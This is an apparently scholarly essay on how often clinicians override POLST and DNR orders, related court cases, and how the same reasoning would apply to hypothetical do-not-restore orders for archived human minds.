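The largest study of hospital care that conflicts with patients' orders is a Washington State study by Lee, Brumback and colleagues, *Association of Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment with ICU Admission* (2020). It used the records of 1,818 chronically ill people to compare their POLST forms with the care they received during their last hospital stay. All of them died between 2010 and 2017 and had been in one of two teaching hospitals during their last six months.

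| General treatment order | Patients | Went to intensive care | Received mechanical ventilation, blood pressure drugs, dialysis or CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort measures only | 401 | 31% | 14% |
| Limited treatment | 761 | 46% | 20% |
| Full treatment | 656 | 62% | not compared with the order |

Of the 1,162 patients whose POLST forms limited treatment, 38 percent received intensive care that potentially conflicted with their form, and 18 percent received life-sustaining treatment that potentially conflicted with it. These figures come from *POLST Documents Linked to Lower Rates of ICU Admission*, the hospice company VITAS's summary of the study.

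*POLST-Discordant Intensive Care Near the End of Life* (Lee, 2019), a thesis on 1,201 of these deaths, counted any intensive care or CPR as discordant for patients who wanted comfort measures only. For patients with limited orders, intensive care for breathing support through a mask did not count as discordant, because the state's form allowed it. Very little of the discordant care was CPR, which only 14 of the 744 patients with limiting orders received.

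Some of the patients had probably changed their minds. The researchers used the last form signed before the hospital stay, and in the thesis that form was typically about four months old. The study would count a man's care as discordant if he had refused intensive care on his form but told the emergency doctor that he would accept a few days of it, even though he got what he asked for. Relatives and other surrogates can also ask for more treatment than the form allows. Lee said in UW Medicine's *Signed orders help patients avoid unwanted ICU care* that discordant care is not always inappropriate but is in many cases a failure of the POLST system.

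In the thesis, as in the Indiana nursing home study, the age of the form made no clear difference, which is evidence against changed wishes as the main cause. About a third of the comfort-only patients who went to intensive care switched to comfort care within 24 hours, perhaps because staff had started treatment before they found the form or reached the family. The records do not include the reasons, so nobody can divide the 38 percent into mistakes and changes of mind.

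Injured patients were the most likely to receive discordant care. Among patients with comfort-only orders, 45 percent of those admitted with an injury received it, compared with 27 percent of the others. Among those with limited orders, the figures were 56 and 39 percent. Lee did not establish why, but trauma teams follow fixed protocols and work fast, and someone who refused intensive care with heart failure in mind may feel differently about a broken hip.

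Patients with cancer were less likely to receive care that conflicted with their orders. Among patients with comfort-only orders, 23 percent of those with cancer received such care, compared with 36 percent of those without cancer. Patients with dementia who had comfort-only orders were also less likely to receive it. Both illnesses tend to follow a course that doctors can predict, which may make an order to stop treatment easier to accept.

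The study included only people who reached hospital and died within six months, so it left out anyone whose form had kept them at home as they wanted. The 38 percent figure is therefore too high to use as a failure rate for POLST forms in general.

### Studies in which care followed the orders

*Relationship of POLST to Hospitalization and ICU Care Among Nursing Home Residents* covers 1.1 million California nursing home residents between 2011 and 2016, including those who never went to hospital. After adjustment, residents with a DNR order and comfort care spent 56 fewer days in hospital and 22 fewer days in intensive care per 100 person-years than residents with no POLST form.

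Unsigned forms, which are not valid orders, had a weaker and less consistent link with hospital use. But residents with an unsigned form for DNR and comfort care still spent 51 fewer days in hospital, almost as large a difference as with a signed one. This suggests that having a valid order did not explain the whole difference. Staff who knew what a resident wanted may have followed those wishes without a valid order, or these residents may have differed in ways the adjustment did not account for.

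*The influence of POLST on treatment intensity at the end of life* (Vranas, Plinke and Bourne, 2021) is a systematic review of 20 studies with 104,554 patients, about a quarter of whom had a POLST form. Most studies linked orders limiting treatment with less intensive treatment and fewer deaths in hospital, especially when the decision came before the patient reached hospital. Once patients were in acute care, a sizeable number probably received treatment that conflicted with their orders. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and 93 percent of the people with forms were white.

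Newer work has not changed this picture much. *Ceiling of Care in Acute Care Settings* cites a later study of 26,128 emergency patients by Vranas and others, in which limits on a POLST form were associated with about one-third the odds of admission to intensive care (odds ratio 0.31, 95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.61). The difference is large, though the estimate is imprecise. In late 2026, *Improving Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST) Documentation* still described the evidence as largely observational.

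*Leveraging the electronic health record to identify delivery of goal-concordant care* divided six months of care for 109 patients into 398 periods and compared each with the goals in the record. Care matched the goals in half of the periods and conflicted with them in 22 percent. The rest could not be classified, usually because no one had recorded a conversation about goals. Conflicts were more common when the patient wanted to maintain or improve function than when the patient wanted to live as long as possible or be comfortable. Lee's team likewise found more discordant care with limited orders than with comfort-only ones, so staff seem to have the most trouble following orders and goals that fall between full treatment and comfort care.

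Relatives give a more favourable account. *Concordance of End-of-Life Care With End-of-Life Wishes* (Glass, Wang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the next of kin of 715 older patients of a Californian health system, and 89 percent agreed that care in the last year had met the patient's wishes. But the same relatives reported that 38 percent of the patients who received CPR had not wanted it. Few patients received CPR, so these cases hardly affected the overall figure. Only 31 percent of those invited took part.

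### Relatives at the bedside

A frightened relative can argue against an order when the patient is in cardiac arrest and unable to defend it. In a survey of Californian nursing homes by Wenger and colleagues, 28 percent reported that a family had disagreed with what was on a POLST form, about four times as many as reported difficulty following the orders.

Staff can't simply ignore the family, because a relative may know that the patient has changed their mind or may have legal authority. In Georgia, a health care agent's directions about life-sustaining treatment override the patient's written instructions, unless the document provides otherwise. Quarles' *Appellate Court Dismissal on Suit regarding Life-Prolonging Care*, a law firm's newsletter, describes a 2023 Indiana court ruling on a family's decision. A woman in her nineties could no longer consent to treatment and had not appointed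 a representative, so all her children and grandchildren had authority to decide, and they had voted unanimously on her care. The DNR provision in her living will was conditional, and a later claim that the treatment was battery failed.

An order that the family can overrule protects the patient mainly from decisions made by strangers. That may suit a patient who trusts their children to judge a situation the patient could not foresee, but not one who signed the order because they expected their children to be unable to accept the death.

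### DNR orders during surgery

People with DNR orders sometimes have operations to repair a broken hip or relieve a blocked bowel, for example. General anaesthesia can stop a patient's breathing and lower their blood pressure, so anaesthetists routinely use breathing tubes and drugs that would count as resuscitation on a ward. The anaesthetic itself may also stop the heart, and the team on hand can often reverse the cause within minutes.

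Hospitals therefore used to suspend DNR orders automatically when a patient went into surgery. The American Society of Anesthesiologists rejected that practice in 1993, and the American College of Surgeons followed in 1994. They recommended what became known as required reconsideration. Before the operation, the surgeon and anaesthetist have to discuss the order with the patient or surrogate, who can choose among several arrangements:

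- Suspend the order completely until the patient has recovered from the anaesthetic.
- Allow some procedures, such as a breathing tube, and refuse others, such as chest compressions.
- Explain which outcomes would be acceptable and let the team decide. A patient might accept treatment for a problem that the team can fix quickly, but not weeks on a ventilator.

They also agree on when the full order resumes. Otherwise, staff may forget to reinstate it, as happened in the case AHRQ PSNet discussed.

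Required reconsideration does not favour either answer. It prevents a surgeon from treating consent to an operation as consent to everything that might follow.

### Bucilla Stephenson's ventilator

Bucilla Stephenson, 91, went into hospital in Augusta, Georgia, with pneumonia in March 2012. In her advance directive, she had refused treatment to prolong her life in certain conditions, including when the treatment's burdens outweighed its benefits, and had named her granddaughter, Jacqueline Alicea, as her agent. In its account of the case, *Doctors Hospital of Augusta et al. v. Alicea, Administratrix* (2016, published on FindLaw), the Georgia Supreme Court viewed the disputed evidence in Alicea's favour, as courts must when deciding whether a case can go to trial.

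Alicea gave the hospital the directive, but staff filed it in the wrong part of the record. She told the surgeon, Phillip Catalano, not to use CPR or heroic measures. Another doctor wrote in the notes that staff must call her before putting Stephenson on a ventilator. On 5 March she agreed to an operation to drain the lung. Nobody told her that it required a breathing tube and a ventilator, and she would have refused if she had known. Required reconsideration calls for the kind of conversation that would have revealed this.

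Two days later, at about four in the morning, Stephenson was struggling to breathe. A nurse asked Catalano whether he wanted to call Alicea. He said he would not frighten her at that hour, and ordered the ventilator. Alicea then had to choose between removing the ventilator, which would have let her grandmother suffocate, and agreeing to more surgery. She agreed to the surgery and later to a feeding tube and a tracheostomy. Stephenson died on 17 March.

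Catalano testified that if the family objected, he could take the tube out, but he could not bring back a dead patient. "My God, we can always undo it," he said. This is the usual argument for treating first, but it leaves out the burden that undoing the treatment placed on Alicea. Five years earlier she had taken her father off a ventilator in the same hospital, and her grandmother had signed the directive partly to spare her from doing that again.

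He had not read the directive or the notes, but Alicea had told him about the directive, and he chose not to ask her. Someone who avoids learning what an order requires is closer to defying it than to being unaware of it.

Alicea sued for negligence, medical battery, breach of agreement, breach of fiduciary duty and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The Supreme Court decided only whether Georgia's statute gave Catalano and the hospital immunity. The statute protects staff who rely in good faith on an agent's decision, and staff who are unwilling to follow it but promptly tell the agent and cooperate in moving the patient to someone who will. On the evidence so far, Catalano had done neither, so the case could go ahead.

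Medical Futility Blog's *Unwanted Treatment Case Going to Trial* (2017) reports that Alicea sought $200,000 in medical expenses, as well as punitive damages and legal fees. The hospital settled for $1 million shortly before the trial, according to Relias Media's *Lawsuits Allege Patients’ End-of-Life Wishes Ignored*, and the family insisted on making the amount public. No court ruled that the doctors were liable.

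### Suing over a longer life

A court awards damages by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Without the unwanted resuscitation, the patient would usually have died. Judges have been reluctant to find that a patient is worse off alive, and most early claims failed for that reason. In a Maryland case that Relias Media describes, staff resuscitated an 83-year-old woman against her written orders, and she recovered fairly well. The hospital argued that even if it had violated her rights, it had not harmed her.

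Lawyers have avoided the difficulty of suing over the extra life by suing over the pain and medical bills instead. A Montana hospital resuscitated Rodney Knoepfle in March 2016 despite his DNR order. The Flathead Beacon reported that staff had confirmed the order by the next day but revived him again with adrenaline. He lived for two more years in worsening health, according to the Professional Negligence Law Reporter. In 2019 a jury awarded $209,000 for medical costs and $200,000 for pain and suffering. The medical blogger Skeptical Scalpel quotes a newspaper report that this was apparently the first American jury verdict for a plaintiff in such a case.

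New York courts have moved in the same direction. Gerald Greenberg, who had advanced Alzheimer's disease, went into hospital in 2016. According to FindLaw, staff had his living will, and his son completed a MOLST for comfort measures only. His wife sued over treatment that went beyond that order. An earlier New York decision had barred claims for "wrongful life", in which the claimed injury is being alive. In 2022 an appeals court allowed her case because she claimed that malpractice had caused him pain and suffering. The hospital later withdrew its appeal, according to *Greenberg v. Montefiore New Rochelle Hospital* by Compassion & Choices, a campaign group that filed a brief in the case.

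Even when a court accepts the claim, the family has to prove it. The New York Appellate Digest (2022) summarises another 2022 case against the same hospital group. It was unclear which of several documents applied and whether the patient had revoked one of them by talking to his agents. Neither side had offered expert evidence on whether the treatment prolonged his life. The agents may also have approved the treatment they were suing over.

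A jury awarded Tuohey's family damages, but an appeals court overturned the award in November 2025 because the family's experts had not explained what a competent hospital would have done, leaving the jury no standard to judge the staff by. Medical Futility Blog's *Failing to Follow POLST Is Medical Malpractice* (2025) points out that the court still rejected the hospital's main legal defences. Families do not need a statute specifically allowing them to sue over a MOLST, and an emergency does not automatically excuse violating one. In *Cianci v University of Rochester* (2026), the Appellate Division, Fourth Department refused in March to reconsider or to allow a further appeal. Swidler and Bomba's *MOLST and the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* offers future plaintiffs the missing standard, arguing that competent professionals follow a MOLST "absent exceptional circumstances".

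Published decisions give an incomplete picture because hospitals settle many of these cases. In Relias Media's *‘Blatant Wrongdoing’*, an ethicist who serves as an expert witness says that most of the cases he has reviewed were settled. Regulators can also fine facilities without a lawsuit, and without anyone having to prove that being alive was an injury. Pope's *Court Cases on Unwanted Medical Treatment* lists dozens of cases since 1983 and notes that regulators regularly fine facilities for failing to comply with advance directives.

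### Who might want to restore the woman

Everything from here on is hypothetical. Several people might have reasons to override the woman's order, and some of their claims resemble ones hospitals already face.

| Who | What they might argue | Closest medical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Her relatives | She would have changed her mind | Families who ask for treatment that a POLST form refuses |
| The archive's owner | The file is company property | None, since a hospital does not own its patients |
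| Investigators | She saw a crime, or was the victim of one | A coroner who orders an autopsy over the family's objections |
| A society that needs her knowledge | People will die without it | Patients who need an organ from someone who refused to donate |

The closest parallel is relatives overriding a patient's order, but an inactive archive, unlike a living patient, does not need a surrogate to make decisions. A son might be right that his mother would have come round to being restored, but he would still be guessing.

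An owner could say that the order does not apply because a profitable new use of the archive is not really restoration, without openly claiming a right to run the archive. The owner would gain from that judgement, so the issuer should decide such questions instead.

Investigators have a precedent in the autopsy, which the state can order without consent because it may reveal a crime. That precedent might support reading her memories, if that were possible without running her, but it does not support restoring her, because an autopsy does not return anyone to consciousness. Doctors do not override a DNR order to resuscitate a dying witness so that detectives can ask who attacked him.

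The comparison with organ donation supports the woman's case. Where the law respects a recorded refusal to donate, doctors leave usable organs in the bodies of people who refused, even though those organs could save several lives. The dead no longer need their organs and would feel no pain if doctors took them. Restoring the woman would impose far more on her than taking organs would impose on the dead.

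### Penalties that do not depend on proving harm

A company that restored the woman could argue, as the Maryland hospital did, that it had only given her more life. She could sue the company herself, but only if it left her running and let her speak to a lawyer. After a secret test run of a few minutes, there would be no plaintiff, and her relatives might have asked for the test.

The law should therefore set a fixed penalty for running an archive against an order, whether or not anyone can prove suffering. The penalty would have to exceed what the company could earn from the restoration. A public body should be able to bring the case, and to seek an injunction if it learns of a planned restoration. The statute should also spell out what a custodian must do, including searching the registry, because no profession yet has a standard of care for archives that an expert could describe to a jury.

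Georgia's rule for unwilling doctors would work well for custodians. A company that did not want to store an archive it could never run would have to tell the registry promptly and keep the archive safe until another custodian took it. The company could refuse to keep storing the archive, but refusing would not give it any right to restore the person.

### An emergency exception

Suppose the woman was a microbiologist and the only person who ever successfully treated a rare infection. Her notes are lost. In 2080 the infection returns and is likely to kill 1,000 people within months. A legislature might let a court authorise her restoration if many people would probably die otherwise, she was probably the only source of the knowledge, and no less intrusive method would work.

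The plan could fail at several points. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80 percent chance that the archive runs properly, 50 percent that her method would work against the new strain, 50 percent that she remembers enough of it, 70 percent that she agrees to help, and 50 percent that the treatment is ready in time. The chance that all five go right is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 7 percent. Restoring her would very probably achieve nothing, but with 1,000 lives at stake, a 7 percent chance amounts to 70 lives saved in expectation, which is a lot to weigh against one refusal.

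Someone who favours the exception can also point out that courts compel unwilling witnesses to testify and governments conscript unwilling soldiers. But those duties fall on people who are already alive and who share in the protection they help to provide. The woman would be woken to be useful, in a world she had asked not to join. I find this reply less persuasive than the danger of abuse on its own, so the practical objections matter too.

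If she woke and refused to help, the people who had restored her would be under great pressure not to accept her answer. They could shut her down, restart the same file and try a different approach, as many times as it took. Unlike an ordinary reluctant witness, each restarted copy of her would have no memory of the earlier questioning.

The word "emergency" is also easy to stretch. Catalano wrote that his patient had been "exigently intubated" before an emergency. A company that wanted to run the archive could describe a shortage or a commercial deadline in similar terms, and a judge with little time would depend on the company's experts to say what the archived person knew. The emergency would not settle whether to keep her running afterwards.

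A better approach, suggested by required reconsideration, is to discuss a foreseeable conflict with the person before it arises. Surgeons can do this shortly before an operation, but for an archive it has to happen when the person signs the form. The form could ask, "If restoring you would probably save many lives, may a court allow it?" If she agreed, she could set limits, such as how long she would help and whether she wanted to go on living afterwards. A blank would count as no, as it does elsewhere on the form.

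If she answered no, the court should have no power to restore her, even to stop the infection. People who could have been saved might die, but the law already accepts this when it lets someone refuse to donate their organs. If courts could override a refusal whenever others needed something badly enough, the right to refuse would not protect the people whose knowledge is most valuable.

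## Which mistake is worse

A custodian that doubts a do-not-restore order could mistakenly restore someone who refused, or leave in storage someone who wanted to come back. Clinicians who doubt a DNR order face a similar problem, and their settled practice is to resuscitate. Their reasons are good in an emergency, but most do not apply when an archive can delay the decision.

### Why doubt favours resuscitation

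The clinical rule depends on three premises:

1. Death is irreversible. If staff withhold CPR from someone who wanted it, nobody can correct the mistake.
2. Minutes matter. The patient will die before staff can finish checking the order.
3. Staff can stop unwanted treatment later. If the order proves valid, they can withdraw the ventilator and let the patient die.

If all three are true, rescuers who start CPR can still stop later, but those who wait lose the chance to resuscitate. The American Heart Association describes rescuers who start CPR while somebody fetches the paperwork and stop once they have read it. Starting first is the rule only when rescuers are in real doubt. In about half of the more than 350,000 cardiac arrests outside American hospitals each year, crews do not attempt resuscitation, in part because some patients show clear signs of irreversible death and others have orders.

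English law has a similar rule. A paper by 39 Essex Chambers (2012) quotes the common-law principle that "doubt falls to be resolved in favour of the preservation of life". The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also makes treatment the legally safer choice for a doctor who is unsure. Doctors who treat a patient are not liable unless they are satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists. If the question goes to court, they may continue life-sustaining treatment until the court decides.

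The argument can work without the second premise. Nancy Cruzan was in a persistent vegetative state after an accident, and a feeding tube could have kept her alive for years. Her parents wanted to stop the feeding, but Missouri required clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. The trial court ruled for her parents, relying on a serious conversation she had had with a housemate. The state's supreme court found the evidence too weak and reversed the ruling. In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Missouri's requirement in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health*. The majority reasoned that nobody could correct a mistaken decision to stop the feeding, while a mistaken decision to continue might still be corrected, since new evidence of her wishes could emerge, or medicine or the law could change.

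### Survival as a harm

Justice Brennan, dissenting, replied that for the patient a mistake "in either direction is irrevocable". A later decision to let her die would not give back the years she had spent in a condition she had wanted to avoid. Brennan also pointed out that a stricter standard of proof prevents one kind of mistake by causing more of the other. He thought the patient should be the one to weigh future medical advances, and that the state should not use them as a reason to keep treating her.

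One objection to the third premise is that staff can stop a treatment but cannot undo having given it. The American Heart Association lists survival with an unacceptable quality of life among the harms of resuscitation.

Stopping can also take much longer than the premise suggests. In May 2024 a 43-year-old Englishman, whom the court called AB, suffered severe brain damage in a cardiac arrest. About a month earlier he had apparently signed a living will refusing life-sustaining treatment if a brain injury left him needing full-time care. Nobody showed it to his doctors for nearly four months, and by then, the judge wrote in *Re AB* (Poole, 2025), "the clock could not be turned back".

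The doctors then continued treatment for another ten months. His family suspected that the document was forged or that someone had pressured him into signing it. The hospital trust wrongly recorded that he had regained consciousness, and did not ask a court to settle the dispute. An expert later found that he often behaved like someone in pain or distress. Poole ruled that the document, if genuine, was valid and applied to his condition. The family dropped its challenge just as the final hearing began, and the court approved an order to withdraw feeding, according to the Court of Protection's *AB (Disclosure of Position Statements), Re*. He died in a hospice.

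Poole accepted that the law allows treatment to continue while a court decides, but said this was no reason to delay going to court. In a 2021 case, he had ruled on a patient's refusal within hours of doctors learning of it. The clinical rule is much easier to defend when doubt lasts hours rather than a year.

The rule can also fail if people are too ready to find doubt. The doctors who first decided not to honour the Miami man's tattoo did not want to take an irreversible path while they were uncertain, and Blumenthal and colleagues objected that this reasoning "potentially undermines all advance directives". Anyone who has signed a refusal might since have changed their mind. If that possibility were enough to set a refusal aside, no refusal would be binding. A doubt should therefore count only when someone can give a specific reason for it.

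### The waiting inequality

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Cruzan* favors continuing life support when a patient's wishes are unclear, but the same reasoning favors leaving the archived woman inactive. Somebody can still restore her next year if new evidence shows that she wanted it. Once the company restores her, it cannot undo what she has experienced, and stopping her might amount to killing her.

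A calculation shows how much depends on time. Let *q* be the probability that a refusal is genuine, *R* the harm of restoring someone who refused, and *N* the harm of losing someone who wanted restoration. While the custodian checks the refusal, the archive has a probability *h* of being lost, and the delay itself does harm *D* to someone who wanted to return. Assume that checking establishes whether the refusal is genuine.

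If the custodian restores the archive now, it does harm only if the refusal was genuine, so the expected harm is *qR*. If it waits, it does harm only if the refusal was not genuine. In that case the person suffers the delay and might be lost altogether, so the expected harm is (1 − *q*)(*D* + *hN*). Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − *q*)(*D* + *hN*) < *qR*.

Suppose that *q* = 0.5, *R* = 60, *N* = 100 and *D* = 1. These numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The choice then depends on *h*:

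| Chance of loss while checking (*h*) | Expected harm of waiting | Expected harm of restoring now | Better choice | Waiting would be better if *q* were above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 30 | Wait | 3% |
| 0.10 | 5.5 | 30 | Wait | 15% |
| 0.59 | 30 | 30 | Equal | 50% |
| 1 | 50.5 | 30 | Act | 63% |

The bottom row resembles a cardiac arrest, in which the patient will die if responders wait for the paperwork. In that row, someone who thinks a refusal has an even chance of being genuine should act, even though overriding a genuine refusal does great harm. The top row is closer to the situation of a well-kept archive, and there even a 4 percent chance that the refusal is genuine is enough reason to wait.

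The bottom row makes CPR look better than it is, because the calculation assumes that CPR works. In the old review of American hospital cases, only 17 percent of patients left the hospital alive. At that rate, a willing patient would lose a 17 percent chance of survival by waiting, and the expected harm of waiting would fall to 0.5 × (1 + 17) = 9. But *R* would also fall, since most people who had refused CPR would die despite it and would not have to live with the result. The balance for a real patient depends on how bad the attempt itself is. Restoring an archive might also fail, in ways that nobody can yet estimate.

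### Decay, delay and harms that are hard to compare

An archive with any fixed chance of loss in each period will almost certainly be lost eventually (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012, *Indefinite survival through backup copies*). The top row of the table assumes a one-year check, a 1 percent chance of loss each year, and that each year of delay adds 1 to the harm. At the same rates, a 33-year check would carry a 28 percent chance of loss, and the expected harm of waiting would be 0.5 × (33 + 28) = 30.5, slightly more than the harm of restoring at once.

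Extra copies greatly reduce the risk of loss. If two custodians each have a 1 percent chance of losing their copy in a year, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both lose it in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If only one loses it, the other can replace it. Sandberg and Armstrong show that an entity has some chance of surviving indefinitely if the number of copies grows logarithmically with time. At that rate, going from 100 years to 1,000 would take as many extra copies as going from 10 to 100.

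However, the failures must be independent. Two companies that use the same faulty storage software could lose both copies in the same week. Making more copies also lowers *h*, but each additional custodian creates another chance for somebody to restore the woman against her will and inflict *R*.

A failing custodian might argue that its case belongs in the bottom row of the table. Suppose the first company will close in 30 days, nobody has agreed to take the archive, and the company's managers propose to restore the woman before she is lost. This differs from a paramedic's emergency because the company can copy the archive to another custodian without running it, while a paramedic cannot make a spare copy of a patient. Restoring her would also not solve the problem, since she would be running on the machines of a company that was about to close.

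The harm from delay is hard to estimate. In a thought experiment discussed below, a restored person feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August, so an inactive mind presumably does not suffer from waiting. But the people she knew will age and die in the meantime, so a year's delay might do her little harm, while after sixty years everyone she was close to could be dead.

A deeper objection is that *R* and *N* do not belong on one scale. Restoring someone against her will violates a decision that was hers to make, and some people would say no amount of benefit to her or others can make up for that. Others would say the same about the loss of a life. But the calculation doesn't always need an exact comparison. In the top row, restoring at once would be better only if *R* were below 2, so someone would have to think that losing a willing person was more than 50 times as bad as restoring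 an unwilling one. People who disagree about the exact figures could still agree to wait.

They would find it harder to agree if checking never settled the matter. For someone who wanted to return, an archive that stays inactive forever because nobody can resolve the doubt is no better than a lost one. The expected harm of never restoring it is then (1 − *q*)*N*, or 50 on the same numbers, compared with 30 for restoring it. The calculation therefore favours restoration on these numbers.

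### Whether leaving a mind in storage is letting someone die

The case for a high *N* is that an archived person is a patient who can still recover. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Hayworth (2010) argues that preserving a brain and later uploading the mind would be a cure for death. He begins with someone whose doctors offer untested surgery for an otherwise fatal aneurysm. On this view, a custodian that never restores a willing person is like a surgeon who could operate but never does.

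The opposite view is that a restored mind would be a new person. An article in Nautilus doubts that an artificial mind could survive by uploading itself to another computer, because a program, like an equation, is not a concrete thing in space and time. If the same is true of an archived human mind, the person who made the archive died when her body did. Leaving the archive inactive would go against her wish for a successor, but it would not let anyone die.

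In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes a position between these, suggesting that death might be a matter of degree. He imagines a conscious AI neighbour, Shriya, who makes a backup every year. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup. She has lost some memories and will have to retake a knitting course. This seems much less bad than an ordinary death, but it would seem much more like one if her last backup had been made when she was five.

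He develops the idea in a later paper, which he excerpts in *New in Draft*. He considers whether a death is worse the more the dead person differs from the backup that replaces them, and whether a life lived separately has value of its own even if the two remain very similar. He describes a "Death Dilemma", in which we must either accept that death comes in degrees or keep a sharp definition of death and accept that it matters much less than it used to.

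Schwitzgebel writes about AI persons, and neither piece deals with somebody who has refused restoration. But Shriya's accident is a minor loss only because someone restores her. If the company that stored her backup never ran it, she would lose everything that death usually takes. Schwitzgebel also thinks that someone who secretly deleted her backup would wrong her by putting her at risk, even if she never needed the backup. Both points suggest that never restoring someone who is willing to be restored is close to letting them die, at least if the restored person would be a continuation of them. A delay is different, because whether they have died in this sense remains unsettled as long as the archive is intact.

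None of this helps a relative who wants to override a genuine refusal. Doctors who let a patient die under a DNR order do not wrong the patient. The dispute about backups matters when nobody can tell whether the person refused, because it affects how large *N* should be. If restoration would only produce a successor, someone might reduce *N* from 100 to 50. If *R* stayed the same, the expected harm of never restoring the archive would then be 25, less than the 30 for restoring it. But *R* might also fall, since waking an unauthorised successor could be a lesser wrong than waking the woman herself.

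Philosophers are unlikely to agree on these values soon, so the rule for lasting doubt needs another justification. The best one is about incentives. If a doubtful order eventually led to restoration, a company that wanted to run an archive could create the doubt itself by damaging the order or losing the records. A rule against restoring people when doubt remains would encourage less abuse, because a company has less to gain from an archive it can never run, though a hostile relative or someone hoping to save money on storage might still have a motive. People who want to return can also protect themselves by registering their consent while they are alive.

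Those who want to restore an archive should therefore have to prove that they are allowed to, much as Missouri required proof from those who wanted to stop Nancy Cruzan's feeding. Brennan's warning still applies, and this rule would leave some willing people in storage for good. The expected harm from this is serious when *q* is 0.5 and *N* is high, but it shrinks quickly as the evidence of refusal improves. At *q* = 0.9, never restoring the archive has an expected harm of 10, compared with 54 for restoring it.

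### When the registry is down or the order is damaged

Suppose an engineer enters the command to restore an archive and the registry does not respond. The archive has no order attached, but it may be an old copy. In the earlier matching example, only 2 percent of archives had valid orders, so the engineer might reasonably think this one probably has none.

Even so, the engineer should wait. If a year's delay causes 1 unit of harm and carries a 1 percent chance of loss, waiting one day has an expected harm of about 0.005, while restoring the archive at once has an expected harm of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2. On these numbers, waiting would be worse only if the outage lasted more than about seven months. A company that treated every outage as permission to restore could also restore all 100,000 of its archives and override 2,000 refusals.

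The restoration software should therefore never treat a lack of response from the registry as a "no order" result, however many queries it has sent. The engineer can query a second copy of the registry or ask the other custodians. If the registry has failed permanently, a public authority should rebuild it from the orders that issuers and custodians hold, and restorations should stop until the registry is rebuilt.

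Suppose a storage fault garbles part of the do-not-restore order attached to the woman's archive. Her name and the date are legible, but several of her choices are not. The digital signature no longer matches, so the custodian cannot tell at first whether the order was damaged by accident or forged. The failed signature should count as a doubt that somebody has to investigate. A badly designed system would reject the order as invalid and treat the archive as if it had none.

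ACEP advises emergency doctors on a similar problem, a POLST form with contradictory orders. If there is time, they should ask the patient, the surrogate or the clinician who signed it. If that fails or there is no time, they should go by any values the patient has expressed, and otherwise by their own judgement of the patient's best interests. A custodian could adapt this advice as follows:

1. Keep the archive inactive and in good condition. If it is in danger, copy it or move it to another custodian, with the damaged order attached.
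2. Look for an intact order in the registry, at the other company and in the issuer's paper files.
3. If nobody finds one, follow every prohibition that is still legible, and treat each illegible line as blank, which gives no permission.
4. If someone claims that the order was a forgery from the start, require specific grounds and take the dispute to a court promptly.

A judgement of best interests, the doctor's last resort, does not belong on this list. Doctors need it because they must act before the patient dies, whereas the custodian can keep storing the archive.

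The fourth step needs a deadline, because the custodian may be content to leave a dispute unresolved, as the hospital trust did with AB. A statute could give the custodian 30 days to apply to a court and let the relatives or the registry apply if it does not. If the court cannot decide whether the order is genuine, the archive should stay inactive, and the parties should be able to return to court if they find new evidence. Someone must keep paying for the storage in the meantime, because a later ruling that the woman had wanted to be restored could not help her if the archive had decayed.

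## Labels, locks and deletion as ways to enforce a refusal

A custodian that decides to leave the woman's archive inactive still has to prevent its own staff, and anyone who buys or steals the file, from running it. A DNR order works only if staff read it and comply, because nothing physically stops a nurse from starting chest compressions. The custodian of an archive, however, can lock or destroy the data.

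The custodian could enforce a refusal at roughly four levels of strength. It could attach a label for staff to follow, or use software that blocks a labelled archive from running. It could encrypt the file, scrambling it so that nobody can read it without a key (a long secret number), and divide the key among several holders. Or it could destroy the key or the data.

| Method | Who can defeat it | How to correct a mistaken order | What happens to copies |
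|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Anyone with access to the file | Remove the label | Earlier copies have no label, and later ones can lose it |
| Software that refuses | Whoever controls the software, or anyone who moves the file to another machine | Lift the block | Only copies on machines with that software are protected |
| Divided key | Enough key holders acting together | Enough key holders combine their shares | Copies of the encrypted file are protected, but unencrypted ones are not |
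| Destruction | Anyone who kept the key or another copy | Impossible if the destruction was complete | Copies that nobody finds survive |

The stronger methods make a mistaken order harder to correct, and none of the four reaches an unencrypted copy that nobody knows about.

### Labels and software that refuses

Data protection law has something close to a label on stored data. *Right to erasure*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, covers organisations that have agreed to delete someone's data but cannot yet remove it from their backups. They must put the data "beyond use", which means holding it until they overwrite it on schedule and using it for nothing else. Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance on the deletion of personal data* (2012) lists four conditions from an earlier version of this policy. The organisation must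 not intend to use the data, must give no other organisation access to it, must protect it with suitable security, and must commit to deleting it permanently once that is technically feasible.

A custodian could promise the woman the first three, with an exception for the research she agreed to, but not the fourth if it meant to keep the archive. Such a label also leaves the file as easy to run as before, so it protects her only from people willing to follow it.

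Software that refuses to run a marked archive would stop honest mistakes too, such as an engineer misreading "on hold". It would not stop the company's administrators, who could change the program, or a thief who copied the file to a computer with different software. The company could require two employees to approve any change, but both would answer to the same managers, who may want the archive run. A mistaken order would be easy to correct, because the software would stop blocking the archive once the registry changed its entry.

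### How deleted data come back

Suppose the first company deletes an archive on 1 March, and its storage system fails on 5 March. Staff reload the most recent usable backup, from 28 February, and the deleted archive reappears. (Engineers call this restoring a backup, but "reloading" avoids confusion with running a mind.) If staff had labelled the archive on 1 March instead of deleting it, the reloaded copy would lack the label.

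The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports on a survey answered by 764 organisations. Half of the responding data protection authorities were concerned about how organisations delete data from backups. Many organisations had no specific procedure and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one.

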